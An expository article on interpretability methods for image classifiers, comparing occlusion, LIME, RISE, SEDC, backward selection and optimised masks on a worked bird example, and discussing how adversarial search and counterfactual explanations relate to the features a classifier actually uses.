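# Explaining black-box image classifiers, and whether adversarial search shows the features they use

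## What it means to explain an image classifier

An image classifier is a trained model that takes an image and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "school bus", "minivan" or "Labrador". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn millions of numerical weights from labelled photographs. Nobody writes down the rule such a network uses to tell a bus from a van, and high accuracy on test images does not reveal it. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) describe a cancer classifier that did well on benchmark data but based its decisions on rulers in the photographs, which were there because dermatologists already suspected cancer.

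Explanation methods try to show which image features a classifier's scores depend on. Many do this without looking inside the classifier, by hiding, altering or inventing image content and recording how the scores change. Quite a few search for the image change with the largest effect, which is also how people make images that fool classifiers. The classifier may therefore use a feature found this way when it classifies ordinary images, or the feature may affect the scores only in images produced by the search.

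A classifier is a function $f$. A colour image $x$ of height $H$ and width $W$ is a list of $3 \times H \times W$ numbers (red, green and blue for every pixel), and $f$ turns that list into a score $f_c(x)$ for each class $c$. Most networks end with a softmax, a step that makes all scores positive and makes them add up to one, so people read them as probabilities. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave Google's Inception network a picture of a dog with a guitar. The three highest scores were 0.32 for electric guitar, 0.24 for acoustic guitar and 0.21 for Labrador, which leaves 0.23 for all other classes combined. One might want to explain why the guitar classes score so high, why electric guitar scores above acoustic, and why a breed of dog comes so close behind.

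Explaining an image classifier usually means naming the features it uses. A feature here is any pattern in an image that can change the classifier's score, such as a colour, a texture, a part of an object, or a faint pixel pattern that no person would notice. Ribeiro and colleagues used patches as explanations, showing the regions that raised each class's score and greying out the rest. They also pointed out that no list of present and absent patches can explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone covers the whole image.

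A saliency map, the most common form of explanation for images, is a heatmap showing how important each pixel or region is to a classifier's score. It shows where the relevant pixels are but not how the classifier uses them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) printed two maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they looked essentially the same.

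### Two meanings of "black box"

Rudin gives two definitions of a black box: a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, or a function that is proprietary. Pedreschi (2018) makes the same distinction in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, between models that are incomprehensible to the people concerned and models that are secret. A model can easily meet one definition without the other. Anyone can download a published network with all its weights and still not understand it, while a secret model may be simple. Rudin's example of the latter is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict re-arrest. It is no more accurate than a three-rule model based on age and past crimes.

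Probing a classifier depends on query access, which means being able to submit images and read the scores without seeing the weights, gradients or internal activations. This is different from whether the model is secret, because a company can keep a model secret and still sell query access to it, or sell no access at all.

The literature uses "black box" both for a model nobody understands and for a model that can only be queried, which is sometimes confusing. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) define a black box as any map from inputs to outputs, typically one produced by an opaque learning process. Their method uses gradient descent. A gradient gives the rate at which a score changes as each input number changes, and computing it exactly requires the network's weights. The method therefore explains black boxes in the first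 sense, but someone with only query access could not run it as published.

*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wagner, Köhler and colleagues, 2019) sorts explanation methods into groups that need different kinds of access to the model. Backpropagation methods send a signal from the class score back through the network to the pixels, so they need gradients. Activation methods, such as Grad-CAM, combine the intermediate values that the network computes on its way to a score, so they need those values. Perturbation methods change the image and monitor the output. Sliding a grey square over the picture or hiding random sets of patches needs only queries, but it takes a long time and produces coarse maps. Optimising a finely detailed mask usually needs gradients.

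### Attacks and explanations as one search

An adversarial example is an image changed so that a classifier errs, usually by a change that people would ignore. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that a network classified correctly and used an optimiser to find the smallest pixel change that would move each one to a class of their choosing. AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled a whole column of unrelated pictures "ostrich" after barely visible changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, stressed that the changes are "small but intentionally worst-case", which distinguishes them from random noise. The problem extends beyond early networks. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses much the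 same definition and reaches the conclusion in its title about convolutional networks, which pass small filters across an image.

Write $\delta$ for the change to the image and $l$ for the class the attacker wants. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest $\delta$ that makes the classifier return $l$. Since the exact problem is hard, they minimised a sum instead:

$$c\,|\delta| + \text{loss}(x+\delta,\; l)$$

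The first term penalizes the size of the change, and $c$ sets the weight of that penalty. The second term is small when the classifier gives the altered image the label $l$.

Now the explanation. Fong and Vedaldi wanted the smallest region whose removal makes a class score collapse. Removal needs two ingredients. A mask $m$ says which parts of the image stay (value 1) and which go (value 0), with shades in between. A reference image $r$ supplies the content that fills the gap, such as grey, noise or a blurred copy of the photograph. In its plainest form the altered image is $m \cdot x + (1-m) \cdot r$, and the search minimises

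$$\lambda\,\|1-m\|_1 + f_c\big(m \cdot x + (1-m) \cdot r\big)$$

Again, the first term penalizes the size of the change, here the amount of image removed, and the second is the classifier's response to the result. Fong and Vedaldi describe attacks as using a "complementary optimization procedure" to theirs. The two methods permit different changes. An attacker may shift any pixel in any direction, provided the shift is tiny. The explainer may only replace existing content with reference content, but the replaced area can be as large and visible as the search requires.

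Despite that restriction, a mask with a separate value for every pixel and colour channel can create patterns that are not in the photograph. Wagner and colleagues started from an all-grey image and used such a mask to restore parts of a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, with "limousine" as the target class. Without a safeguard, the search produced an image, made up mostly of artificial structures, that the VGG16 network classified as a limousine with probability 1. This image does not explain anything in the photograph, although the procedure was an explanation method with the target class changed.

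Here, an adversarial search is any search over image changes that optimises the classifier's score, whether the aim is attack or explanation. The term covers the search for a counterfactual image, which is a version of an image, changed as little as possible, that receives another class. The ostrich images fit this definition. The term also covers feature visualization, which synthesises an image to activate one unit or class score as strongly as possible. An adversarial search can produce an artefact, meaning a pattern that raises the score because the search constructed it but plays no part in decisions on ordinary images. Its results are not necessarily false, however. Fong and Vedaldi wanted to characterise the network "under normal operating conditions", but found that their own masks were "strongly attracted" to such artefacts.

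### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that a person cannot weed out the artefacts just by looking at the result. They write about language systems, but the argument applies equally to images. They separate plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. People can judge plausibility but not faithfulness by eye, because anyone who knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation.

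Explanations can also help people make better decisions without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights showed what the model relied on.

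It is also not enough for an explanation to match the model's outputs, because it can still misdescribe how the model computes them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race, so a second model that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions, but explaining them as "because of race" would be wrong because the original model does not use race.

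An explanation of an image classifier may also look absurd and be right. Carter and colleagues searched for sufficient subsets, which are minimal sets of pixels that keep the classifier's score above a threshold when all other pixels are masked. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small pictures in ten classes, three types of convolutional network needed on average less than 5 per cent of the pixels to stay at least 99 per cent confident. To a person, the remaining pixels look like scattered dots. Carter and colleagues left them that way because making the explanation easier for people to read would hide the fault they were looking for. If a classifier relies on nonsense, a faithful explanation of it will look like nonsense. But a broken explanation method also produces nonsense, so an explanation's appearance is very weak evidence for or against it.

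Faithfulness also depends on which images are considered. Fong and Vedaldi treat an explanation as a rule that predicts the classifier's output, and measure its faithfulness by how often the rule is wrong over some distribution of images. A rule could therefore predict the scores of half-greyed pictures almost perfectly and fail on untouched photographs. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will ever find a strictly faithful explanation, and propose asking instead whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model and particular inputs. The field has not agreed on how to measure this degree of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, since every available test is a proxy that rests on assumptions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive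 Feature Attribution*, similarly hold that every method that divides a score among the input features makes assumptions, and that the choice of reference is one of them.

### Four claims about a yellow bus

Much of the disagreement about these methods comes from treating several different claims as one. For example, Wagner and colleagues studied VGG16, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They searched for the sparsest version of an image that preserved the original class score. The sparse images of minivans kept mostly edges and lost the colour, while those of school buses kept the yellow. The school bus result could be taken to support several different claims about how VGG16 classifies school buses.

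At the least, the altered image shows that VGG16 gives a certain score to a picture in which the yellow remains and most other content is gone. This is the response claim, that the classifier gives this score to this altered image. Anyone can check it by feeding the image back to the model. If the score matches the reported one, the claim holds, however strange the image looks. It also holds for the grey limousine. Saliency maps drawn from gradients do not automatically support even this claim, because a heatmap is not an image that the classifier has scored.

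The data claim is that the exposed pattern predicts the label in the dataset. For example, ImageNet pictures with a lot of this yellow tend to be school buses. One could establish this by counting pictures, without a classifier. Fong and Vedaldi found a less obvious example. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", their mask for the GoogLeNet network singled out the spoon rather than the jar of sauce, and when they looked through some of the ImageNet pictures in that class, spoons did seem to outnumber jars. The data claim can also be true of patterns too faint to see. A non-robust feature is a pattern that predicts the label in the data but that a very small change to the image can reverse. If such features exist, some adversarial noise is real statistical evidence for a label, even though people don't perceive it.

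Showing that a pattern predicts the class does not establish the use claim, that the classifier relies on the pattern when it classifies ordinary images, because a dataset usually contains more predictive patterns than any one network needs. Carter and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of pixels in CIFAR-10 test images that mattered most to one ResNet18 network, which then classified the reduced images with 94.8 per cent accuracy. On the same reduced images, accuracy was 25.8 per cent for a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, and 29.2 and 27.5 per cent for networks of two other designs. These results are above the 10 per cent expected by chance but far below the first network's accuracy, which shows that networks trained on the same images can respond to different patterns in them.

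The bus example also leaves open whether the network depends on yellow in ordinary photographs. Yellow may be enough to maintain the score when the search has removed nearly everything else. But an untouched photograph also contains the windows, the wheels and the road, and the network might give the same answer without the yellow. Wagner and colleagues evidently saw this, because they called the masks a "first indication" and went on to swap the colour channels of whole photographs.

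The description claim is that the classifier responds to what a person's name for the pattern describes, such as "yellow". This can be false even when everything else, including the use claim, is true. VGG16 receives three numbers per pixel and has no concept of yellow. It might respond to a narrow band of orange-yellow, to any large patch with little blue in it, or to yellow next to black. Each of these would leave yellow pixels in the mask, but they would lead to different predictions for a lemon-coloured van or a school bus at dusk. The difficulty is more basic with adversarial noise, because people have no name for it. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020), a survey that counts adversarial examples among the tools of interpretation, lists the obscurity of the noise as their disadvantage.

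A single query settles the response claim, so the dispute is about the data, use and description claims, mainly the use claim. When an adversarial search exposes a feature, the central question is what would justify concluding that the classifier uses that feature on ordinary images and that people have named it correctly.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether adversarial search shows the features a classifier uses, and they address different parts of the question. Mathematical results limit what any method could infer from any classifier's scores. Researchers can test the search itself by giving it a target that is not in the picture, as with the limousine, or by constraining it and seeing which features still appear. Scores based on deleting and restoring pixels measure responses to altered images, so they support the use claim only with a further argument. Training a new classifier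 on only the exposed features tests the data claim. To test the use claim against a known answer, researchers plant a trojan, an association between a trigger feature and a wrong class, and check whether an explanation recovers it. Asking people to name the trigger then tests the description claim. The most direct evidence comes from ordinary photographs. If VGG16 relies on yellow, somebody should be able to predict which unaltered pictures it will get wrong.

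## Methods that hide parts of an image

The simplest way to probe a classifier from outside is to cover part of a picture and see whether the score falls. The methods in this section all build their altered images $e$ with the blend of original and reference image described earlier:

$$e = m \cdot x + (1-m) \cdot r$$

These methods differ in how they choose the mask $m$ and in what they compute from the scores. Some use masks that are fixed in advance or drawn at random, while others search for the mask with the most extreme score. None of them tries every mask, because there are too many. Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols (2021), in *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks*, call this a combinatorial explosion, since a picture cut into only 37 segments has about 137 billion possible masks.

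A small invented example makes the methods easier to compare. Take a photograph of a bird, cut into four segments: beak, wing, branch and sky. The classifier gives the class "bird" a score of 0.9 if the beak or the wing is visible, and 0.1 if both are hidden, in which case another class wins. With $z = 1$ for a visible segment and $z = 0$ for a hidden one, the score is

$$f = 0.1 + 0.8 \cdot \max(z_{\text{beak}},\, z_{\text{wing}})$$

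So the classifier responds to the beak and the wing, either one is enough, and the branch and the sky make no difference.

### Fixed and random masks

Zeiler and Fergus introduced sliding occlusion in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), to find out whether a network locates the object in a picture or relies on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. If $e_u$ is the image with the square at position $u$, the importance of that position is the drop in score:

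$$I(u) = f_c(x) - f_c(e_u)$$

This method needs only query access to the classifier. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) ran it for comparison in *RISE*, using a square 64 pixels wide that moved 8 pixels at a time. If the square stays inside an image of 224 by 224 pixels, it has 21 positions in each direction, which requires 441 queries.

For the bird, suppose that the square covers exactly one segment at a time. If it hides the beak or the wing, the other is still visible, so the score stays at 0.9. Hiding the branch or the sky doesn't change the score either, so all four segments get an importance of zero. A square large enough to cover the beak and the wing together would lower the score by 0.8. The size of the square therefore affects both how sharp the map is and whether it picks up features that can stand in for each other. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compared squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide on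 a picture of a cat and chose 35 based on how the map looked, as a good compromise between sharp and smooth.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) hides several parts at once. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain the picture of the dog with the guitar. An algorithm first divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME then greys out random sets of superpixels, queries the classifier on each altered image, and fits a linear formula that predicts the score from which superpixels are visible. With $z_j$ for the visibility of superpixel $j$, the fit minimises

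$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\Big(f_c(e_z) - w_0 - \sum_j w_j z_j\Big)^2$$

The weight $w_j$ is the importance of superpixel $j$. The factor $\pi(z)$ shrinks as more of the image is hidden, so images close to the original count more. Ribeiro and colleagues also limited the explanation to $K$ superpixels, ten in the guitar example. They chose these with the lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, then fitted their weights by least squares.

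LIME only needs to query the classifier, typically about 1,000 times per image. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) used 1,200 queries for up to 150 superpixels, with a 70 per cent chance of keeping each one. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues took around ten minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception network.

The bird has only 16 possible masks. If all of them count equally, the best linear fit is

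$$g = 0.3 + 0.4\,z_{\text{beak}} + 0.4\,z_{\text{wing}}$$

LIME thus picks out the right two segments, but its formula gives the wrong score for every mask. It predicts 1.1 with both segments visible, 0.7 with one and 0.3 with neither, while the true scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. A sum of separate contributions cannot represent the rule that either segment is enough. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the image, it may have no faithful linear explanation.

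The value of 0.4 also depends on how LIME weights its samples. If each hidden segment halves a sample's weight in the fit, the two importances fall to about 0.27. They approach zero, the value sliding occlusion gave, as the weight concentrates on almost intact pictures. LIME and occlusion give different results for the bird because they use images at different distances from the original photograph.

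RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) uses random masks too, but does without a fitted formula. It defines the importance of a pixel $u$ as the average score over all masks that leave the pixel visible:

$$S(u) = \mathbb{E}\big[f_c(e) \mid m(u)=1\big] \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[m(u)]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_c(e_i)\, m_i(u)$$

The right-hand side is the estimate from $N$ random masks, which amounts to a sum of the masks, each multiplied by its score. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that the first form is exact only for masks of zeros and ones, whereas the masks used in practice have soft edges. To make each mask, Petsiuk and colleagues drew a 7 by 7 grid of random zeros and ones, enlarged it smoothly to the size of the image and shifted it by a random number of pixels. They used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, with only query access to each network.

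With each segment of the bird picture visible half the time, the mean score is 0.9 when the beak is visible, and also when the wing is. When the branch is visible, there is a three in four chance that the beak or the wing is visible too, so the mean score is $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$. The sky also gets 0.7. This is the average over all masks, and therefore the value of any segment that makes no difference to the score, so the branch and the sky are unimportant even though their values are close to the beak's. Values in a RISE map should be compared with that average, which varies from picture to picture.

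### Searching for the decisive parts

LIME and RISE choose their masks without regard to the scores, which gives them some protection against artefacts. Suppose one mask in a thousand has an outline that happens to fool the classifier. About four of 4,000 RISE masks would have such an outline. Since each pixel is visible in roughly 2,000 masks, those four could change a pixel's average score by no more than about 0.002. A search that tries thousands of masks and keeps the one with the most extreme score would probably return one of the four. The harder a method searches and the more freedom it has in shaping the mask, the more likely it is to return such a mask. Averaging does not protect against an error that all the masks share, such as a fill colour that suggests a class.

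SEDC (Search for EviDence Counterfactual) searches over whole segments. Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, adapted it from a method for explaining document classifications. It looks for a set of segments $E$ whose removal changes the predicted class $c$, with the condition that removing only part of $E$ does not:

$$\text{class}(x \setminus E) \neq c, \qquad \text{class}(x \setminus E') = c \ \text{ for every smaller } E' \subset E$$

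A set that meets both conditions is irreducible. The algorithm first removes each segment on its own. If no removal changes the class, it takes the segment whose removal lowered the score most and tries removing each of the other segments along with it. It keeps extending the most promising set that it has not yet extended until the class changes.

This search needs only queries to the classifier, and the number of queries depends on the picture. Vermeire and Martens divided a photograph of a chihuahua into 37 segments. When SEDC replaced two segments near the nose with the average colour of the image, Google's MobileNet V2 classified the dog as a French bulldog. Finding two segments out of 37 takes at least $37 + 36 = 73$ queries, and finding five would take at least 175. The search alone does not guarantee that the result is irreducible. On 100 pictures of cats, checking all subsets confirmed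 that 96 results were irreducible and found a smaller set in two cases. The other two results had so many subsets that the check did not finish within 15 seconds.

For the bird, removing any one of the four segments leaves the score at 0.9, so after the first round SEDC has no basis for choosing which segment to build on. If it happens to start with the beak, it finds the beak and wing after seven queries. If it starts with the branch, it may end up with the branch, beak and wing, and then has to discard the branch when it checks subsets. Either way, the final answer is the beak and wing.

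*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) uses backward selection to find sufficient subsets, which are parts of an image that are enough to keep the class. Starting from the full image, the procedure repeatedly masks the remaining pixel (or segment) whose loss lowers the score least, until nothing is left. It then restores pixels in reverse order until the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. The restored pixels form the first sufficient subset. The procedure masks these for good and starts again on the rest of the image, stopping when what remains can no longer reach the threshold.

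For the bird, a first pass might remove the sky, the beak, the branch and finally the wing. Restoring the wing brings the score back to 0.9, so the wing is a sufficient subset. A second pass without the wing finds the beak. The procedure then stops because the remaining branch and sky score only 0.1. Carter and colleagues prove more generally that when a score is the maximum of several separate patterns, each strong enough to reach the threshold, backward selection returns every pattern as its own subset. When the score is the minimum of the patterns, so that the classifier needs all of them, backward selection returns them as one combined subset. For more complicated functions, they guarantee only that no single pixel of a subset is superfluous, and a smaller subset might exist elsewhere.

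Backward selection works with query access but takes very many queries. For $p$ pixels, one pass takes $p + (p-1) + \dots + 1$ queries, or about $p^2/2$. That is 524,800 queries per subset for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 1,024 pixels, and about 1.26 billion for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Sending the queries in batches shortens the wait but doesn't reduce their number. A forward search, which adds the most helpful pixel at each step, would often be much quicker because it could stop at the threshold. Carter and colleagues preferred backward selection because a forward search handles interactions badly. If a classifier needed the beak and the wing together, neither would raise the score alone, so a forward search would have no basis for picking either first.

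The mask of Fong and Vedaldi involves the hardest search, because every value of the mask can vary continuously between 0 and 1. It comes in two versions. The deletion version is the search described earlier, which minimises the hidden area, weighted by $\lambda$, plus the remaining score. The preservation version looks for a small region that maintains the score:

$$\min_m\; \lambda\|m\|_1 - f_c(e)$$

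The factor $\lambda$ is the penalty for each unit of area that the mask hides or keeps. When Fong and Vedaldi used blur as the reference, the mask set the strength of the blur at each pixel instead of mixing two pictures.

For the bird, with a penalty of $\lambda$ per segment, the loss in the deletion version is 0.9 if nothing is hidden, $\lambda + 0.9$ if only the beak is hidden, and $2\lambda + 0.1$ if both the beak and the wing are hidden. The best mask has the lowest loss, so it hides both if $\lambda$ is below 0.4 and nothing if $\lambda$ is above 0.4. The preservation version keeps just one of the two, with a loss of $\lambda - 0.9$, as long as $\lambda$ is below 0.8. The loss is the same for the beak and the wing, so which one is kept depends on where the search begins. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) removed the dependence on $\lambda$.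 It fixes the area of the mask, finds the mask of that area with the highest score, and then looks for the smallest area that reaches a chosen score.

For the bird picture, the deletion version must remove two segments, while the preservation version needs to keep only one. Wagner and colleagues generally found the opposite on real photographs, where deleting the evidence for a class took fewer pixels than preserving it. The bird classifier can rely on either the beak or the wing, so both must be removed before the score falls. If it needed both together, removing one would change the class, but preserving the class would require keeping both.

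Both versions use gradients, which query access does not provide directly. Fong and Vedaldi ran 300 steps on GoogLeNet, each with a forward and backward pass through the network. Someone with only query access could estimate the gradient by changing each value of the mask slightly in turn. The GoogLeNet mask had 784 values, in a 28 by 28 grid, so 300 steps would take about 235,000 queries. The finished mask is easier to check, because anyone who can query the classifier can give it the masked image and see whether the score changes as predicted. In one photograph of a truck, another saliency method highlighted the back bumper, but when Fong and Vedaldi blurred a box around the bumper, the truck score rose from 0.717 to 0.850.

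With this much freedom, the search is especially prone to artefacts, so Fong and Vedaldi smoothed and jittered the mask to discourage them.

Work in 2026 has focused on reducing the number of queries a search needs and giving it a better starting point. Many current methods divide the image into regions and repeatedly add the region that raises the score most. For 64 regions, a complete ranking takes $64 + 63 + \dots + 1 = 2{,}080$ queries. *PhaseWin* (2026) reduces the growth in queries from quadratic to nearly linear by discarding weak candidates early and comparing the rest in small groups. Its guarantee of near-greedy results assumes that each added region helps less than it would have helped earlier. This assumption holds for the bird when a search restores regions, since the wing adds nothing once the beak is visible. It fails when a search removes regions, because hiding the beak alone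 has no effect, but hiding the wing as well lowers the score by 0.8.

The starting point matters for the same reason. If a gradient search for the bird's deletion mask began with the untouched picture, it would find no direction in which the score falls. Fong and Vedaldi avoided this by starting with the smallest central circle that suppressed the score by 99 per cent. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer two ways to find a starting point using only queries to the classifier. CoPAIR merges the regions into larger groups and tests the best groups singly and in pairs, so it can detect parts that affect the score only in combination. TRACE draws random masks with a fixed number of visible regions, keeps those with the highest scores and draws the next round mostly from the regions they leave visible. It returns the best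 mask it has tested, which may not be the best possible.

Gu and colleagues report better results than earlier searches on ResNet-101 and on two versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. They measured this using insertion and deletion scores, which track the classifier's score as important regions are restored or removed. Their searches maximise nearly the same quantity, so the gain shows that they found masks with more extreme scores. It is much weaker evidence that the classifier relies on those regions in ordinary photographs, and a stronger search might also be better at finding artefacts. But because the masks consist of whole regions, the search can produce far fewer patterns than one that sets every pixel separately.

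### Why correct results disagree

For the same bird and the same classifier, the methods give these results:

| Method | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding occlusion | Drop in score when one part disappears from an intact picture | 0 for every segment |
| LIME, all masks weighted equally | Contribution of each part in the best linear formula | 0.4 for beak and wing, 0 for branch and sky |
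| RISE | Mean score when the part is visible | 0.9 for beak and wing, 0.7 for branch and sky |
| SEDC | Irreducible set whose removal changes the class | Beak and wing together |
| Backward selection | Separate sets that are each enough for the class | Beak; wing |
| Optimised mask, deletion | Smallest region to hide for a low score | Beak and wing together |
| Optimised mask, preservation | Smallest region to keep for a high score | Beak or wing |

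These results are all correct, and they differ because the methods measure different properties of the same function. Sliding occlusion correctly shows that the classifier would still recognise the bird if a leaf covered its beak, but the zeros don't mean that the classifier ignores beaks. Similarly, the preservation mask might show only the wing, which doesn't mean that the beak plays no part. A disagreement between two methods is therefore weak evidence that either is unfaithful, at least until it is known whether they measure the same thing.

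Published comparisons do not always take this into account. Vermeire and Martens compared SEDC with LIME and SHAP on 100 cat pictures. SHAP is a relative of LIME that divides the score among the segments by a rule from game theory. For each picture, they removed as many of each method's top-ranked segments as SEDC had needed to change the class. This changed the class in 48.7 per cent of cases for LIME, 61.9 per cent for SHAP and 100 per cent for SEDC. SEDC could not have scored lower, because it stops only when the class has changed. LIME estimates average contributions, and the segments with the largest averages are not necessarily the ones that determine which of two similar classes the classifier chooses.

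Their other finding is a more serious problem for LIME. Over ten runs on the same picture with 1,000 samples each, on average only 68 per cent of the segments that appeared in any LIME explanation appeared in all ten. For SHAP the figure was 60 per cent. A difference in questions cannot explain this, because only the random masks changed between runs of the same method on the same picture and classifier.

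### Choosing the segments and the reference image

How an image is divided into segments can change the result as much as the choice of method. If the segmentation algorithm had put the beak and the wing into one segment, sliding occlusion would have given that segment an importance of 0.8 instead of giving zero everywhere. LIME's usual algorithms group pixels by colour and position, which works acceptably for objects in photographs but has little to do with how a printed page is organised.

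Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, tested this on a ResNet-50 that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices, budgets and forms. They ran LIME repeatedly on the same page and compared the rankings of its segments. The average correlation between runs was 0.43 with Quickshift, a common superpixel algorithm, and 0.93 with the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text. Some of that gain probably comes from having fewer segments to rank. A plain grid of 16 squares reached 0.98, and the correlation for text boxes fell to 0.62 when they added ever finer grids.

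A second result is harder to explain by the number of segments. The text boxes revealed that the classifier relied on identification codes printed on the pages, a known flaw of this dataset. Superpixels often hid this reliance, since a superpixel that contains half a code and some blank paper cannot isolate the code. Even so, LIME's linear formula accounted for at most 57 per cent of the variation in the scores with any segmentation, so much of the classifier's behaviour on the masked pages remained unexplained.

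Comparisons between methods can also mislead when each method comes with its own segments and masks. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, recombined the components of five methods in over 300 ways. They tested the combinations on AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and scored them by deleting the most and the least important pixels first. With thousands of random masks, LIME's fit and RISE's average scored almost the same, at 25.8 and 25.6 per cent. With only 50 masks, LIME dropped to 6.8 per cent and RISE to 16.0. There were up to 49 segments, so LIME then had to estimate about as many weights as it had samples. Switching from a square grid to superpixels made more difference than switching between most of the formulas.

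The reference image can introduce new evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background may look like a balloon to a classifier. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) recommends random pixel values over a grey square because they are less likely to add a new feature. A reference can also remove too little. Black hides almost nothing in a dark picture, and a classifier can often recover a small blurred area from its surroundings. Vermeire and Martens suggest blur where fine detail matters, and an average colour where the classifier relies on shapes and edges. But following that advice requires knowing roughly what the classifier responds to.

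Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, show how much can depend on this choice. They ran LIME with eight different fill colours on a picture of a sticking plaster, which InceptionV3 recognised as "band-aid". None of the eight explanations ranked the plaster as the most important segment, but it came first when LaMa, a network trained to complete damaged pictures, filled the gaps with plausible background. Flat colours tend to fail when the fill resembles what it replaces, or when the outline of the hole reveals the object. This is only one image, and the main reason to think the plaster should come first is that people expect it to, although the network's gradients also pointed to it.

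Lindl and colleagues also used InceptionV3's internal features to measure how far the altered images lay from real photographs. The distance was 6.7 with LaMa, 30.5 with LIME's default, which fills each superpixel with its mean colour, and 56.5 with DeepFill, an older inpainting network. By this measure, a generated background is not always more realistic than a flat colour.

A good inpainting network may put back what the mask was meant to remove. In one picture of rose hips, the mask left a few pixels uncovered at the edges, and LaMa reconstructed the fruit from them. Lindl and colleagues had to extend the masks by several pixels to remove it. Without that margin, a high score after inpainting would not show that the classifier can do without the rose hips, because they would still be in the picture.

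## Methods that alter an image or build one

A mask can only replace parts of a photograph with a reference image. It can show that the bird score depends on the beak or the wing, but not what would have to appear in the picture for the classifier to output "aeroplane". To find that out, a search must be able to change pixel values or build a new picture. This also gives it more ways to produce artefacts, so the results depend heavily on which changes a method permits.

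### The nearest input of another class

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, had loan applicants in mind rather than images. Their model explanation runs roughly: you earn £30,000 and the bank refused you a loan, but with £45,000 you would have got it. To find such a statement, they keep the model fixed and look for an altered input $x'$ that minimises

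$$\lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $y'$ is the score the applicant wants, and $d$ measures how far the altered input is from the original. The search raises $\lambda$ until the score is close enough to $y'$.

This is nearly the same formula that Szegedy and colleagues minimised to turn photographs into ostriches. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, write both searches as one problem:

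$$\min_{x'}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{class}(x') = l \neq \text{class}(x)$$

Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". They also warned that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for images until someone found a way to restrict the search to realistic images.

The choice of distance measure $d$ can determine which features a counterfactual changes. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, they searched for changes that would lower the prediction to the average. With plain squared distance, and race restricted to its two recorded values, the search proposed an exam score of 45.9 and an impossible grade average of −1.6. When they instead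 summed the absolute changes, each scaled by how much that variable usually varies, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4. Both answers are correct response claims about the same network. A counterfactual shows that one change is enough to produce the target prediction, but it provides little information about the features it leaves unchanged. One that changes a student's race shows that the prediction depends on race, but the prediction may still depend on race when the counterfactual doesn't change it.

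### A linear example

Take a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1. Suppose that the classifier is linear, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, that every weight is either $+0.05$ or $-0.05$, and that a positive score means "cat". The photograph scores 4. Now move every value by 8/255, about 0.03, in the direction that lowers the score. The total shift is

$$3072 \times 0.05 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 4.8$$

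so the score falls to −0.8 and the classifier no longer answers "cat". Nobody would notice any of the single changes. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the score by only about 0.09, because the ups and downs mostly cancel.

Goodfellow and colleagues used this kind of sum to explain why adversarial examples exist. Other researchers dispute that explanation for deep networks, but the arithmetic holds for a linear classifier.

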